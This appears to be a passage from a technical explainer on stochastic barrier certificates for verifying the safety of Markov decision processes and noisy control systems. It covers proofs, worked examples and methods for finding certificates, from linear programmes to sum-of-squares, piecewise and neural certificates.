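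Every dangerous run has to cross the level B = 0, so checking the rate of change of B only at that level is enough if the rate must be strictly negative there. If the rate may also be zero, the check can fail, as a counterexample from Prajna shows. Let ẋ = 1, with starting states at or below −1 and unsafe states at or above 1, and take B(x) = x³. The rate of change is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, so B passes the check, yet every run from a starting state moves through zero to the unsafe states.

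The states with B ≤ 0 form a set that remains invariant under every disturbance, like the robust sets described earlier. This version is therefore of little use against an unbounded disturbance, as with the classical shield. For random systems, Prajna instead requires that the expected value of B does not rise.

### The conditions for a Markov decision process

Prajna developed the stochastic version for continuous time and published it with Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas in 2007, in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) traces a general form of the condition to Harold Kushner's work on stochastic stability in the 1960s.

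For an MDP, a barrier certificate B has to satisfy three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
3. For every safe state x, some action u satisfies Σ T(y | x, u) · B(y) ≤ B(x) + c, summed over all states y.

The constant c ≥ 0, called the drift allowance, is the largest expected growth of B allowed in one step. When c = 0, the values of B along a run form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. Steinhardt and Tedrake introduced the version with c > 0, known as a c-martingale, for safety verification in 2012.

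The guarantee applies to any policy that always chooses actions satisfying the third condition. Under such a policy:

- The probability of failure within N steps is at most B(x₀) + cN, where x₀ is the starting state.
- If c = 0, the probability of ever failing is at most B(x₀).

If the system can start anywhere in a set of states, the bound uses the largest value of B on that set in place of B(x₀). The constant function B = 1 satisfies all three conditions with c = 0, but it proves only that the failure probability is at most 1. Proving that the failure probability is within a tolerance ε requires a certificate with B(x₀) + cN ≤ ε.

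### Proof of the bounds

The proof follows the value of B along a run x₀, x₁, x₂, … of such a policy.

1. Stop the run at its first unsafe state. Let Y_k be the value of B at time k if the run is still going, and its value at the stopping state otherwise.
2. The expected growth of Y_k in one step is at most c. Before the run stops, this is the third condition. Afterwards Y_k no longer changes.
3. Over N steps, the expected growth is at most cN, so E[Y_N] ≤ B(x₀) + cN.
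4. If the run has failed by time N, then Y_N ≥ 1 by the second condition. If it hasn't, then Y_N ≥ 0 by the first. The average of Y_N is therefore at least the probability of failure. This is a case of Markov's inequality.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give the bound for N steps. If c = 0, the bound is B(x₀) for every N, however large, so it also applies to the probability of ever failing.

The first step matters because B may fall again after an accident. Without it, if a run crashed at time 10 and later returned to a low value of B, the average at time N would not reflect the crash. The step is unnecessary in a model where unsafe states are absorbing and B is at least 1 on them, because B then stays at or above 1 after a crash.

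By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale starting at B(x₀) ever reaches a level v with probability at most B(x₀)/v. Setting v = 1 gives the infinite-horizon bound for c = 0. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) applies the inequality to systems with drift by first turning the process into a supermartingale. For a constant drift allowance, adding c(N − k) to Y_k is enough. The sum starts at B(x₀) + cN, and its expected value never rises.

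*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that the bound also follows from the value recursion. Let F_k(x) be the probability of failing between time k and time N from state x. F_N is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so it is never above B. If F_{k+1}(y) ≤ B(y) + c(N − k − 1) for every state y, then F_k(x) ≤ B(x) + c(N − k), because averaging over the next state adds at most another c. At k = 0 this is the bound above. The certificate thus replaces the exact failure probabilities with an upper bound equal to B plus c for each remaining step.

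The drawback is that a single constant c has to cover the worst safe state, however rarely the system goes there. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the example of a point on a line that moves at each step by a normally distributed distance with standard deviation 0.1. It starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and has to stay between −1 and 1 for 10 steps. The simplest candidate for B is 0 inside the safe range and 1 outside. A point at the edge leaves with probability 0.5 in one step, so c = 0.5 and the bound on the failure probability is 10 × 0.5 = 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A fourth-degree polynomial that rises gradually towards the edges lowers the bound to 0.1725.

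### Two certificates for the four-state robot

For the robot, a certificate is a list of four numbers, one each for D, a, b and X. The tight certificate uses the least failure probabilities themselves, (0, 1/46, 5/23, 1), or about (0, 0.0217, 0.2174, 1). The loose one is (0, 0.05, 0.24, 1). Both are non-negative and equal 1 at the crash, so only the third condition remains to be checked:

| State and action | Tight: present value | Tight: expected next value | Loose: present value | Loose: expected next value |
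|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, careful | 1/46 ≈ 0.0217 | 0.1 · 5/23 = 1/46 | 0.05 | 0.1 · 0.24 = 0.024 |
| a, fast | 1/46 ≈ 0.0217 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| b, the only action | 5/23 ≈ 0.2174 | 0.2 + 0.8/46 = 5/23 | 0.24 | 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.24 |

Under the tight certificate, careful driving satisfies the condition with c = 0, but fast driving doesn't. The certificate therefore proves that the careful robot, starting from a, crashes with probability at most 1/46, which is the exact crash probability.

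With the loose certificate, both actions in state a satisfy the condition with c = 0. This certificate proves weaker bounds on the crash probability, 0.05 from a and 0.24 from b, but they hold for every policy, including one that switches randomly between careful and fast driving. No smaller bounds hold for every policy, because a robot that always drives fast crashes with exactly these probabilities.

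Rounding can invalidate a certificate. If the tight values are rounded to 0.0217 and 0.2174, the expected next value under careful driving is 0.02174, slightly more than the current value of 0.0217, so the third condition fails for c = 0. Raising them to 0.0218 and 0.2175 fixes this but makes the bound slightly higher.

Ville's inequality also bounds the probability that the certificate reaches an intermediate level. Under careful driving from a, the tight certificate is 1/46 at a and 5/23 at b, so the robot visits b or crashes with probability at most (1/46)/(5/23) = 0.1. The bound is again exact, since careful driving leads to b with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the dock.

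A positive drift allowance permits lower values of B at the start. For example, (0, 0, 0.2, 1) satisfies the conditions under careful driving with c = 0.02, because the expected next value at a is 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02. The resulting bound from a is 0.02N, which is slightly better than 1/46 for one step but worse for two or more, and it reaches 1 at 50 steps. The robot doesn't need the allowance, because the danger ends at the dock and a useful certificate with c = 0 exists.

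### Where the proof breaks

If B is negative somewhere, the fourth step of the proof fails, because low values in safe runs can offset the high values in failed ones. An example for the robot is B = (−1, 0, 0.2, 1). Fast driving from a has an expected next value of 0.95 · (−1) + 0.05 · 1 = −0.9, which is below the present value of 0. The third condition also holds at D and b with c = 0. Without the first condition, B(a) = 0 would prove that a robot driving fast never crashes, but it crashes in 5 per cent of runs.

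If B is never below −m, shifting and rescaling can repair it. The function (B + m)/(1 + m) is non-negative, is still at least 1 on unsafe states, and has a drift allowance of c/(1 + m). In the robot example, m = 1 and the repaired function is (0, 0.5, 0.6, 1). The bound from a is now 0.5, which is correct but far too high to be useful.

A similar error can arise when the conditions are checked only on part of the state space. For continuous systems, engineers often check B on a bounded region. Prajna stops a run when it leaves that region, so his bound covers only accidents that happen before then. The state in his differential equations moves continuously and has to pass through the region's boundary, but in a discrete-time system random noise can carry the state far beyond the boundary in a single step, to a point where nobody has checked B.

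Suppose fast driving takes the robot to the dock with probability 0.93, into a crash with probability 0.05 and off the map with probability 0.02. Leaving the off-map state out of the calculation amounts to setting B to 0 there, which gives an expected next value of 0.05 and makes the loose certificate appear valid. But if the robot always crashes off the map, the true failure probability is 0.07.

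One remedy is to treat everything outside the safe set as unsafe, as Laurenti and Lahijanian do by requiring B ≥ 1 at all those states. Another is to assume that the state never leaves the region. Anand, Murali and colleagues (2022), in *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, make this assumption for some of their results and suggest modelling a run that would leave the region as frozen at its last state inside. They consider this natural for physical quantities that stay within fixed limits. It is harder to defend for a vehicle that a gust can blow off its path, because the model then leaves out everything that happens after the gust.

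Unbounded noise also restricts the choice of c. Since the heated room eventually leaves its temperature range under any policy, any certificate for it with c = 0 must have B(x₀) ≥ 1. A certificate for 50 minutes with a tolerance of 0.02 needs B(x₀) + 50c ≤ 0.02. Since B cannot be negative, c can be at most 0.0004.

### Certificates that contract

The term cN grows at the same rate at every state, although many systems tend to return to the middle of the safe set after a disturbance. Santoyo and colleagues take this into account by letting the limit on the next value depend on the present one:

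Σ T(y | x, u) · B(y) ≤ λ · B(x) + c, with 0 < λ < 1

When B(x) is above c/(1 − λ), its expected next value is lower than its present value. At lower values, B may still grow. The other two conditions are unchanged, and the bound on the probability of failure within N steps depends on how c compares with 1 − λ:

- If c ≤ 1 − λ, the probability is at most 1 − (1 − B(x₀)) · (1 − c)^N.
- If c > 1 − λ, the probability is at most λ^N · B(x₀) + c · (1 − λ^N)/(1 − λ).

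Santoyo and colleagues write these bounds with 1/α̃ in place of λ and β̃ in place of c. Setting λ = 1 recovers the ordinary condition and the bound B(x₀) + cN.

Induction on the number of steps proves both bounds. For the first bound, suppose that from every state x the probability of failure within k steps is at most 1 − (1 − B(x)) · (1 − c)^k. Averaging over one further step replaces B(x) by at most λB(x) + c. The result is at most 1 − (1 − B(x)) · (1 − c)^(k+1) if 1 − λB(x) − c ≥ (1 − B(x)) · (1 − c), which simplifies to cB(x) ≤ (1 − λ)B(x) and holds whenever c ≤ 1 − λ.

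The two bounds differ for the system introduced at the beginning, which has an independent failure risk of 0.001 per step. Let B be 0 while the system works and 1 once it has failed, so that c = 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the ordinary bound is 0 + 1,000 · 0.001 = 1, which gives no information about the failure probability. The contracting bound is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.63, which is the exact failure probability. Santoyo and colleagues state that their bounds are never worse than the ordinary one and often better. But if c > 0, the contracting bound approaches 1 as N grows and the ordinary bound eventually exceeds 1, so neither gives a useful guarantee for an infinite horizon.

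### Control barrier functions under noise

Many control engineers use a function h with the opposite orientation, where h ≥ 0 on safe states and h < 0 on unsafe ones. In a system without noise, h is a discrete-time control barrier function if every state x has an action that makes the next value of h at least αh(x), for a constant α between 0 and 1. If the controller takes such an action from a safe state, h may shrink towards zero but can't become negative.

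With noise, Cosner and colleagues apply the condition to the expected next value of h. They assume that h never exceeds some M > 0 and that 0 < α < 1. If the expected next value of h is at least αh(x) at every state, then

probability of failure within N steps ≤ 1 − (h(x₀)/M) · α^N

for a safe starting state x₀. This is a contracting certificate in different notation. The function B = 1 − h/M is non-negative and exceeds 1 wherever h is negative. Its expected next value is at most αB(x) + 1 − α, so λ = α and c = 1 − α. Cosner and colleagues also allow a constant δ in the condition, which becomes αh(x) + δ. This changes c to 1 − α − δ/M, and their two bounds for exits from the safe set then match the two contracting bounds above.

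They prefer this form to a c-martingale because the c-martingale bound grows linearly with time. One of their examples is a point on a line with h(x) = 1 − x², so the safe range is from −1 to 1. The controller can choose the mean m of the next position, which has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The expected value of h after the step is 1 − m² − σ², so steering to m = 0 satisfies the condition with α = 1 − σ². For σ = 0.1 and a start at zero, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe range within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, about 0.63. The c-martingale bound with c = 0.01 would be 1.

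The theorem also covers larger violations, where h falls below −γ for some γ > 0. If δ = 0, the bound on their probability is

1 − ((h(x₀) + γ)/(M + γ)) · ((Mα + γ)/(M + γ))^N

In the same example with γ = 0.5, the probability that the point goes beyond about 1.22 on either side within 100 steps is at most about 0.49. This bound can be useful when a small overshoot does less damage than a large one.

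Controllers often evaluate h at the expected next state because this is easier than calculating the expected value of h. In the example, the shortcut gives 1 − m², which omits the σ² lost to noise. By Jensen's inequality, the shortcut never underestimates the expected value if h is concave, meaning that it curves downwards like 1 − x². A controller that uses the shortcut may therefore violate the condition on which the bound depends. Cosner and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a margin. For a smooth concave h, a margin of half its greatest curvature times the total variance of the noise is always enough.

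In 50 trials per controller, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk along a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide. The corrected controller left the path least often and by the smallest distances, compared with a standard control barrier function and a controller that ignored safety. In another simulation, of a point mass in a square, the theoretical bound was far above the share of 500 runs that left the safe set. The correction appears to help in practice, but the bound may be too loose to show how safe the controller is.

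### Checking B over several steps

A function may rise in one step and still fall over several. Anand and colleagues use this to obtain a guarantee for an infinite horizon even though c > 0. For a system whose policy is already fixed, they keep the first two conditions and let the expected value of B grow by at most c in any one step, but they require that it does not grow over k steps. They call such a function a k-inductive barrier certificate and prove that

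probability of ever failing ≤ k · B(x₀) + k(k − 1)c/2

The formula follows from splitting the run into k sequences. For i = 0 to k − 1, sequence i contains the states at times i, i + k, i + 2k and so on. Along each sequence, B is a supermartingale. Its expected first value along sequence i is at most B(x₀) + ic, so by Ville's inequality B reaches 1 along that sequence with probability at most B(x₀) + ic. Adding these bounds over all k sequences gives the formula. In this proof, the run continues past its first unsafe state, so the growth conditions must also hold at unsafe states.

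Anand and colleagues illustrate the method with a system whose seven states are numbers. It starts at 0.2, moves to 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, and eventually reaches the unsafe state, 10, with probability 0.01. No linear function B(x) = px + q with c = 0 proves anything about this system's safety. The mean state rises from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first step, so p cannot be positive, and B is therefore at least as high at the start as at the unsafe state.

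The function B(x) = 0.1x + 0.01 works with k = 3 and c = 0.02. Its expected value rises from 0.03 at the start to 0.05, then falls to about 0.037 and 0.0297, just below where it began. Anand and colleagues set the limit on the starting value at 0.05 and obtain a bound of 0.21 on the failure probability. The actual starting value of 0.03 would give 0.15. A larger k makes the growth condition easier to meet in some systems but weakens the bound. With their limit of 0.05 and c = 0.02, the bound exceeds 1 from k = 9 onwards.

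An ordinary certificate gives a much better bound in this example if it need not be linear. If B(x) is the probability of failure from state x, it satisfies the conditions with c = 0 and gives a bound of exactly 0.01. The same construction works in any MDP with a fixed policy and absorbing unsafe states, because the failure probability at a safe state is the average of the failure probabilities at the next states. The k-step condition is therefore useful mainly when B is limited to simple functions, such as low-degree polynomials. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) also widens the choice of certificates by using several functions together to bound the probability of staying safe.

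## How a barrier certificate is found

Checking a given B takes one inequality per state and action. The usual way to find B is to fix a form with unknown parameters, such as one value per state or the coefficients of a polynomial, and compute them with a solver. Let γ be the largest value of B on the possible initial states. The solver minimises γ + cN, the bound on the probability of failure within N steps, subject to the barrier conditions. The difficulty of this problem depends on the form of B and on whether the policy is already fixed.

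### One number per state

In a finite MDP, B is a list of numbers, and its expected next value is a weighted sum of them. If the growth condition has to hold for every action, the search is a linear programme:

minimise γ + N · c

subject to B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x

B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x

B(x) ≤ γ for every starting state x

Σ T(y | x, u) · B(y) ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x and every action u, summed over all states y

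and c ≥ 0

The resulting bound holds for any policy. For the four-state robot starting in state a, the programme returns γ = 0.05 and c = 0, which give the same bound as the loose certificate.

To certify one fixed policy, the designer keeps only the inequalities for the actions that policy takes. With careful driving and a horizon of two or more steps, the programme returns the exact infinite-horizon value of 1/46. For a single step, a positive drift allowance c gives a tighter bound. The optimum is B = (0, 0, 2/11, 1) for D, a, b and X, with c = 1/55 and a bound of about 0.018.

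The search is harder if each state needs only at least one action that satisfies the growth condition, because the solver must then choose an action for each state as well as the values of B. A linear programme cannot express this choice, because the average of two of its solutions is always a solution, and here the average can fail. For the robot with c = 0, the list (0, 0.03, 0.25, 1) is valid under careful driving, and (0, 0.05, 1, 1) is valid under fast driving. Their average is (0, 0.04, 0.625, 1). At a, the expected next value of this average is 0.0625 under careful driving and 0.05 under fast driving, and both exceed its current value of 0.04.

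Binary variables can make the choice by switching the growth inequalities on and off, as in the mixed-integer programme of Gao and colleagues.

Policy iteration is an alternative for c = 0. It computes the failure probabilities of one policy, switches to any action with a lower expected next value, and repeats. Starting with fast driving, it obtains the robot's loose certificate. Under this certificate, careful driving has the lower expected next value at state a, so the method switches to it and obtains the tight certificate. Switching back to fast driving would not lower the expected next value under the tight certificate, so the method stops.

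Policy iteration can miss the best policy when waiting is safe. Suppose a robot can either stand still without risk or make a move that crashes with probability 0.05. If the initial policy is to move, standing still for one step and then moving has the same value, 0.05, so policy iteration does not switch, although standing still forever would never fail. In a finite MDP, the value recursion avoids this problem and gives the best certificate with c = 0. Choosing actions becomes a serious obstacle when B has a restricted form, as it must in a continuous state space.

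### Polynomials and sums of squares

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so the conditions cannot be listed one by one. If the dynamics and B are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming replaces them with a finite problem. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative, and a solver can search for such sums efficiently. For a fixed policy, the method has four steps:

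1. Choose a degree for B, which leaves a fixed number of unknown coefficients.
2. Insert the next state into B, multiply out, and replace each power of the noise with its average, called a moment. The expected next value is then a polynomial in x whose coefficients depend linearly on the unknowns.
3. Describe each region by an inequality g(x) ≥ 0. To ensure that a polynomial q is non-negative there, require q(x) − λ(x) · g(x) to be a sum of squares, where λ is an unknown sum of squares too. Inside the region λ(x) · g(x) is at least 0, so q(x) must be as well.
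4. Write each polynomial that has to be a sum of squares as z(x)ᵀ Q z(x), where z(x) is a list of monomials such as 1, x and x². The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such matrix Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues.

The result is a semidefinite programme. Because it is convex, a solver can find the multipliers λ and the best B of the chosen degree. The toolbox *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026) uses this formulation with γ + cN as the objective. It also handles non-polynomial dynamics if the user supplies piecewise linear upper and lower bounds on them.

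A system on a line is simple enough to solve by hand. Let

x′ = 0.5x + w

where w is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The system starts at 0, and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. Try B(x) = px² + r with p and r at least 0. The noise has mean 0 and an average square of 0.01, so the expected next value is

p · (0.25x² + 0.01) + r

and the growth condition becomes

B(x) + c − E[B(x′)] = 0.75p · x² + (c − 0.01p) ≥ 0

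With z(x) = (1, x), the matrix Q has c − 0.01p and 0.75p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is positive semidefinite exactly when c ≥ 0.01p. The condition on the unsafe states requires p + r ≥ 1. The solver therefore minimises r + 0.01pN subject to p + r ≥ 1. For N below 100 the solution is p = 1 and r = 0, which gives

B(x) = x² and c = 0.01

Over 10 steps, the bound on the failure probability is 0 + 10 · 0.01 = 0.1. For N above 100, the best choice is the constant B = 1, which gives only the trivial bound of 1.

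Higher powers of x give much better bounds for this system. For B(x) = x⁴, the calculation also needs the fourth moment of the noise, 3 · 0.1⁴ = 0.0003. The expected growth is 0.0003 + 0.015x² − 0.9375x⁴, which is largest at x² = 0.008.

| B(x) | Drift allowance c | Bound over 10 steps from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| x⁴ | 0.00036 | 0.0036 |
| x⁶ | about 0.000034 | about 0.00034 |

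All three bounds are still far too high. The position settles into a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.115, so the edge is more than eight standard deviations away, and the true probability is below 10⁻¹⁵.

Raising the degree enlarges the semidefinite programme. The sum-of-squares test can also reject a valid B, because non-negative polynomials in more than one variable, unlike those in one variable, are not always sums of squares.

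### Searching for B and the controller together

When the policy is also unknown, the coefficients of B multiply those of the controller. The robot shows this in its simplest form. If it drives carefully from a with probability q and fast otherwise, the growth condition at a with B(D) = 0, B(X) = 1 and c = 0 is

q · 0.1 · B(b) + (1 − q) · 0.05 ≤ B(a)

The condition is bilinear because it contains the product q · B(b). It is linear in q when B is fixed and linear in B when q is fixed, but not linear in both. When a polynomial controller appears inside a polynomial B, the products can contain higher powers of the controller's coefficients. In either case, the problem is no longer convex, and a solver may return a poor solution.

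A common remedy is to fix a controller and search for B, then fix B and search for a better controller, and repeat. The previous solution stays available at every step, so the bound never gets worse. But this alternation can stop before it finds the best controller. Suppose the robot starts with fast driving, and the programme minimises only B(a). Fast driving never visits b, so B(b) doesn't affect the bound, and the solver may return (0, 0.05, 1, 1). With this B, careful driving has an expected next value of 0.1, which looks worse than 0.05, so the search stops. If the solver had returned 0.24 for B(b), the search would have switched to careful driving and reached a bound of 1/46.

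Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, avoid the products by treating the input u as another variable beside the state. With a single input, they require

B(x) + c − E[B(x′) | x, u] − (u − λ(x))

to be non-negative, where λ is an unknown polynomial that serves as the controller. Setting u = λ(x) removes the last bracket and leaves the ordinary growth condition. Since λ is added to the expression instead of inserted into B, all unknown coefficients appear linearly.

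As printed, however, their condition cannot hold, because it covers every real u. B is never negative, so a large enough u always makes the expression negative. The condition needs another multiplier to restrict u to the allowed range. Even then it is strict, because every allowed input above λ(x) must satisfy the growth condition too. Jagtap and colleagues suggest substituting the controller, once found, into the dynamics and searching for B again, which can tighten the bound. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Polynomial Time-Delayed Systems* (2026) extends control barrier certificates to polynomial systems whose next state also depends on earlier ones.

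### Learning from counterexamples

For a finite set of inputs, Jagtap and colleagues use counterexample-guided search instead:

1. Choose a form for B, values for γ and c, and a finite sample of states.
2. Find coefficients that satisfy the barrier conditions at the sampled states. At each one, at least one input must satisfy the growth condition.
3. Search the whole state space for a state that violates a condition.
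4. If there is none, B is a certificate. Otherwise, add the state to the sample and return to step 2.

At any one state, the conditions are linear in the coefficients of B. The second step therefore solves a set of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which satisfiability solvers such as Z3 can handle. The third step fixes B and solves a nonlinear problem in x. A numerical optimiser can miss a violation, so Jagtap and colleagues recommend checking the final candidate rigorously.

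Counterexample-guided search and sum-of-squares search have both been applied to a heated room that starts between 21 °C and 22 °C and must stay above 20 °C and below 23 °C at 50 time points, five minutes apart. With three valve settings, counterexample-guided search finds a fourth-degree B with γ = 0.008313 and c = 0.0003125, so the failure probability over 49 steps is at most about 0.024. With a continuously adjustable valve, sum-of-squares search gives γ = 0.015625 and c = 0.00125, which raises the bound to about 0.077.

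FAUST², a tool that replaces a continuous system with a finite one and bounds the error, puts the second controller's failure probability between 0.00036 and 0.00055. That is less than a hundredth of the bound its certificate proves. FAUST² also finds a time-dependent policy with a failure probability below 0.0000002, so the polynomial search missed far safer controllers.

The room also shows why the final check matters. The printed certificate for the three valve settings is

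B(x) = 0.2167x⁴ − 18.6242x³ + 600.32x² − 8,599.8x + 46,196

At 21.5 °C this formula gives about 7, although B should be at most 0.0083 there. Rounding in the coefficients is enough to explain the difference, because terms of up to about 280,000 have to cancel almost exactly. Anyone using such a certificate has to keep the coefficients at full precision and check the version that will run.

### Piecewise-constant certificates

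Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, give up smoothness. They divide the safe set into K cells and let B take a constant value b_i on cell i and 1 outside the safe set. The expected next value from a state x is then

Σ b_j · T(X_j | x) + T(X_u | x), summed over the cells X_j

where X_u is the unsafe set. This requires only the probabilities of reaching each cell, and the dynamics need not be polynomial.

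For x′ = 0.5x + w, a barrier that takes only two values on the safe range gives a much smaller bound than the polynomials. Let B be 0 for |x| < 0.5, b for 0.5 ≤ |x| < 1, and 1 for |x| ≥ 1. From the outer part of the safe range, the next state is unsafe with probability at most 2.9 · 10⁻⁷ and stays in the outer part with probability at most 0.5. The growth condition holds there with b = 5.8 · 10⁻⁷, because 0.5b + 2.9 · 10⁻⁷ is no larger than b. From the inner part, the system reaches the outer part with probability at most 0.0062, so c = 0.0062b ≈ 3.6 · 10⁻⁹. Over 10 steps the bound is about 3.6 · 10⁻⁸, compared with 0.00034 for x⁶.

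The transition probabilities vary within each cell, so Mazouz and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound for each. The growth condition must hold for every distribution that fits these bounds. This condition again contains products of unknowns, the values b_j and the probabilities p_ij. But here the probabilities are chosen to make the barrier's bound as bad as possible, and this worst case can be computed exactly. Mazouz and colleagues present three ways to solve the problem.

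The first is a single linear programme. For fixed b, a smaller linear programme finds the worst distribution from a cell by maximising the expected next value. Its dual is an equivalent minimisation in which b appears only in linear constraints. Any feasible point of the dual gives an upper bound on the worst case, so the dual variables can be added to the main programme.

The second method keeps a finite list of distributions for each cell and alternates between two steps. First, a linear programme finds the best b for the listed distributions. This programme has the same form as the every-action programme for an MDP, with distributions in place of actions. The method then finds the worst distribution from each cell under this b. It gives every destination its lowest possible probability, then assigns the remaining probability to destinations in descending order of b, up to each one's upper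 limit. If the resulting distribution violates the growth condition, the method adds it to the list. Unlike the polynomial counterexample search, the method always ends, because each cell has only finitely many extreme distributions.

The third method treats γ + cN as a convex function of b and reduces it by gradient descent. It may stop short of the optimum, but it can calculate the worst growth exactly for any b, so the resulting bound is weaker but still valid.

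Mazouz and colleagues test all three methods on a two-dimensional version of x′ = 0.5x + w that starts near one edge of a rectangular safe set. With 64 cells, the first two methods prove a staying probability of at least 0.992 over 10 steps, and gradient descent proves 0.952. A polynomial needs degree 36 to reach 0.992, and degree 4 gives only 0.582. When the safe set contains two small obstacles, a polynomial of degree 30 gives a bound of only 0.075, compared with 0.929 for a piecewise function with 5,890 cells. The polynomial must rise to 1 at each obstacle and cannot fall quickly enough around it, whereas a piecewise function can be high in a few cells and low next to them. But the partition must be fine enough, because 900 cells give only 0.494.

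In that work the controller is already part of the dynamics. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) adds a choice of input, like the choice of action in a finite MDP. Each cell has one input u_i, which must satisfy the growth condition throughout the cell.

### Neural certificates

A neural network can also adapt to irregular unsafe sets, but proving that it satisfies the barrier conditions everywhere is difficult. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) trains the network first and checks it afterwards. The training loss combines violations of the first two conditions with an estimate of γ + cN. Only the estimate counts early in training, then weight shifts towards the violations.

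The check divides the state space into cells and computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network in each. It also divides the noise into cells. Averaging a linear upper bound on B at the next state over the noise then requires only the probability of each noise cell and the mean of the noise within it. The largest gap between this average and the lower bound on B at the current state is a valid c. If the result is too loose, the method splits the cells that might contain the worst state and discards the others.

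The method of Mathiesen and colleagues proves a staying probability of 0.992 on a two-dimensional polynomial system, while the best polynomial certificate in their comparison proves 0.681. But they set B to 0 outside the region they analyse, so with unbounded noise their bound omits accidents that happen after the system leaves that region.

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues train the controller and the certificate together and use failed checks to improve both. Their certificate V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/ε on unsafe states, where ε is the tolerance. Multiplying V by ε gives the usual scale. V must also fall by a fixed positive amount on average in every step until the system reaches a target region, unless V has already reached 1/ε. With probability at least 1 − ε, the system then reaches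 the target without meeting an unsafe state first, which is a stronger guarantee than safety alone.

The search is a loop:

1. Train an initial controller by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for unsafe states.
2. Train V and the controller to satisfy the conditions at a sample of states.
3. Check the conditions over the whole state space with a grid.
4. If the check fails, add the violating states to the sample, refine the grid and train again.

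Bounds on how quickly the functions change make it possible to extend a check at finitely many grid points to the states between them. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be these bounds (Lipschitz constants) for the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, then between a state and its nearest grid point V(x) changes by at most L_V · τ, and the expected next value of V by at most L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π) · τ. The expected decrease at each grid point must therefore exceed the sum of these two amounts. The training loss penalises large Lipschitz constants because smaller ones allow a coarser grid.

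The loop verified a 93.3 per cent probability of reaching the target safely for a linear system, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a collision-avoidance task. Žikelić and colleagues also started from controllers with too little initial training. They found no certificate for any of the three problems when they kept these controllers fixed. Training the controller and certificate together succeeded for the linear system, with 96.7 per cent, and for collision avoidance, with 80.9 per cent, but failed for the pendulum. Joint training can repair a poorly trained controller but needs a reasonable starting point.

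### What a failed search shows

A search can fail because the system is unsafe, the form of B is too simple, or the solver missed a solution. In the counterexample-guided method of Jagtap and colleagues, a contradiction at the sampled states proves that no certificate of the chosen form exists for the given γ and c. For example, the system x′ = 0.5x + w has no certificate of the form B(x) = px² with c = 0.005, because the state x = 1 requires p ≥ 1, while x = 0 requires 0.01p ≤ 0.005 and hence p ≤ 0.5. However, B(x) = x⁴ works with an even smaller c. The search may also run forever without finding a certificate or a contradiction. When the loop of Žikelić and colleagues reaches its time limit, it returns "Unknown".

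Even the best B for a finite system can fail to certify a safe policy. Careful driving from a cannot crash within one step, but the linear programme proves only a bound of 1/55, so a designer with a tolerance of 0.01 would find no certificate. The bound is loose because the programme uses the same B and c at every step. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, let B change with time and obtain tighter bounds, including when the obstacles move. For polynomials, the search remains a convex sum-of-squares programme. In the robot example, B can be (0, 0, 0.2, 1) before the step and (0, 0, 0, 1) after it, which proves the exact bound of 0 from a.

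Suppose a finite MDP has an infinite horizon, c = 0 and a fixed policy. If no B has γ ≤ ε, the policy's failure probability exceeds ε from some starting state. Otherwise, the function that maps each state to the policy's failure probability from that state would be a B with γ ≤ ε.

A weaker result holds for some continuous systems. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists if a continuous-time system meets its safety requirement with some margin, the noise acts in every direction, and the boundary of the safe set is sufficiently regular. A failed search at any particular degree is still inconclusive, because a polynomial of higher degree might succeed. To show that a controller is too dangerous, a designer needs a lower bound on its failure probability, for example from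 a finite approximation with a known error.

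## The two guarantees side by side

A PCIS and a barrier certificate both put an upper limit on the failure probability, and both do it by simplifying the same calculation. Laurenti and Lahijanian write this calculation as a value recursion for failure, where F_k(x) is now the failure probability from time k onwards under the best policy:

F_N(x) = 1 for every unsafe state x, and 0 for every safe state

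F_k(x) = 1 for every unsafe state x

F_k(x) = min over u of Σ T(y | x, u) · F_{k+1}(y) for every safe state x, summed over all states y

A computer can run this recursion exactly in a finite MDP, but in a continuous space each step would require solving an optimisation problem at each of infinitely many states, so a designer has to approximate.

### Two approximations of one recursion

The PCIS calculation sets the value to 1 at every state outside the set Q, not only at unsafe states, and keeps the rest of the recursion unchanged. Raising some values can never lower an average or a minimum, so the result is at least F_0(x). If Q contains all the safe states, the result equals F_0(x).

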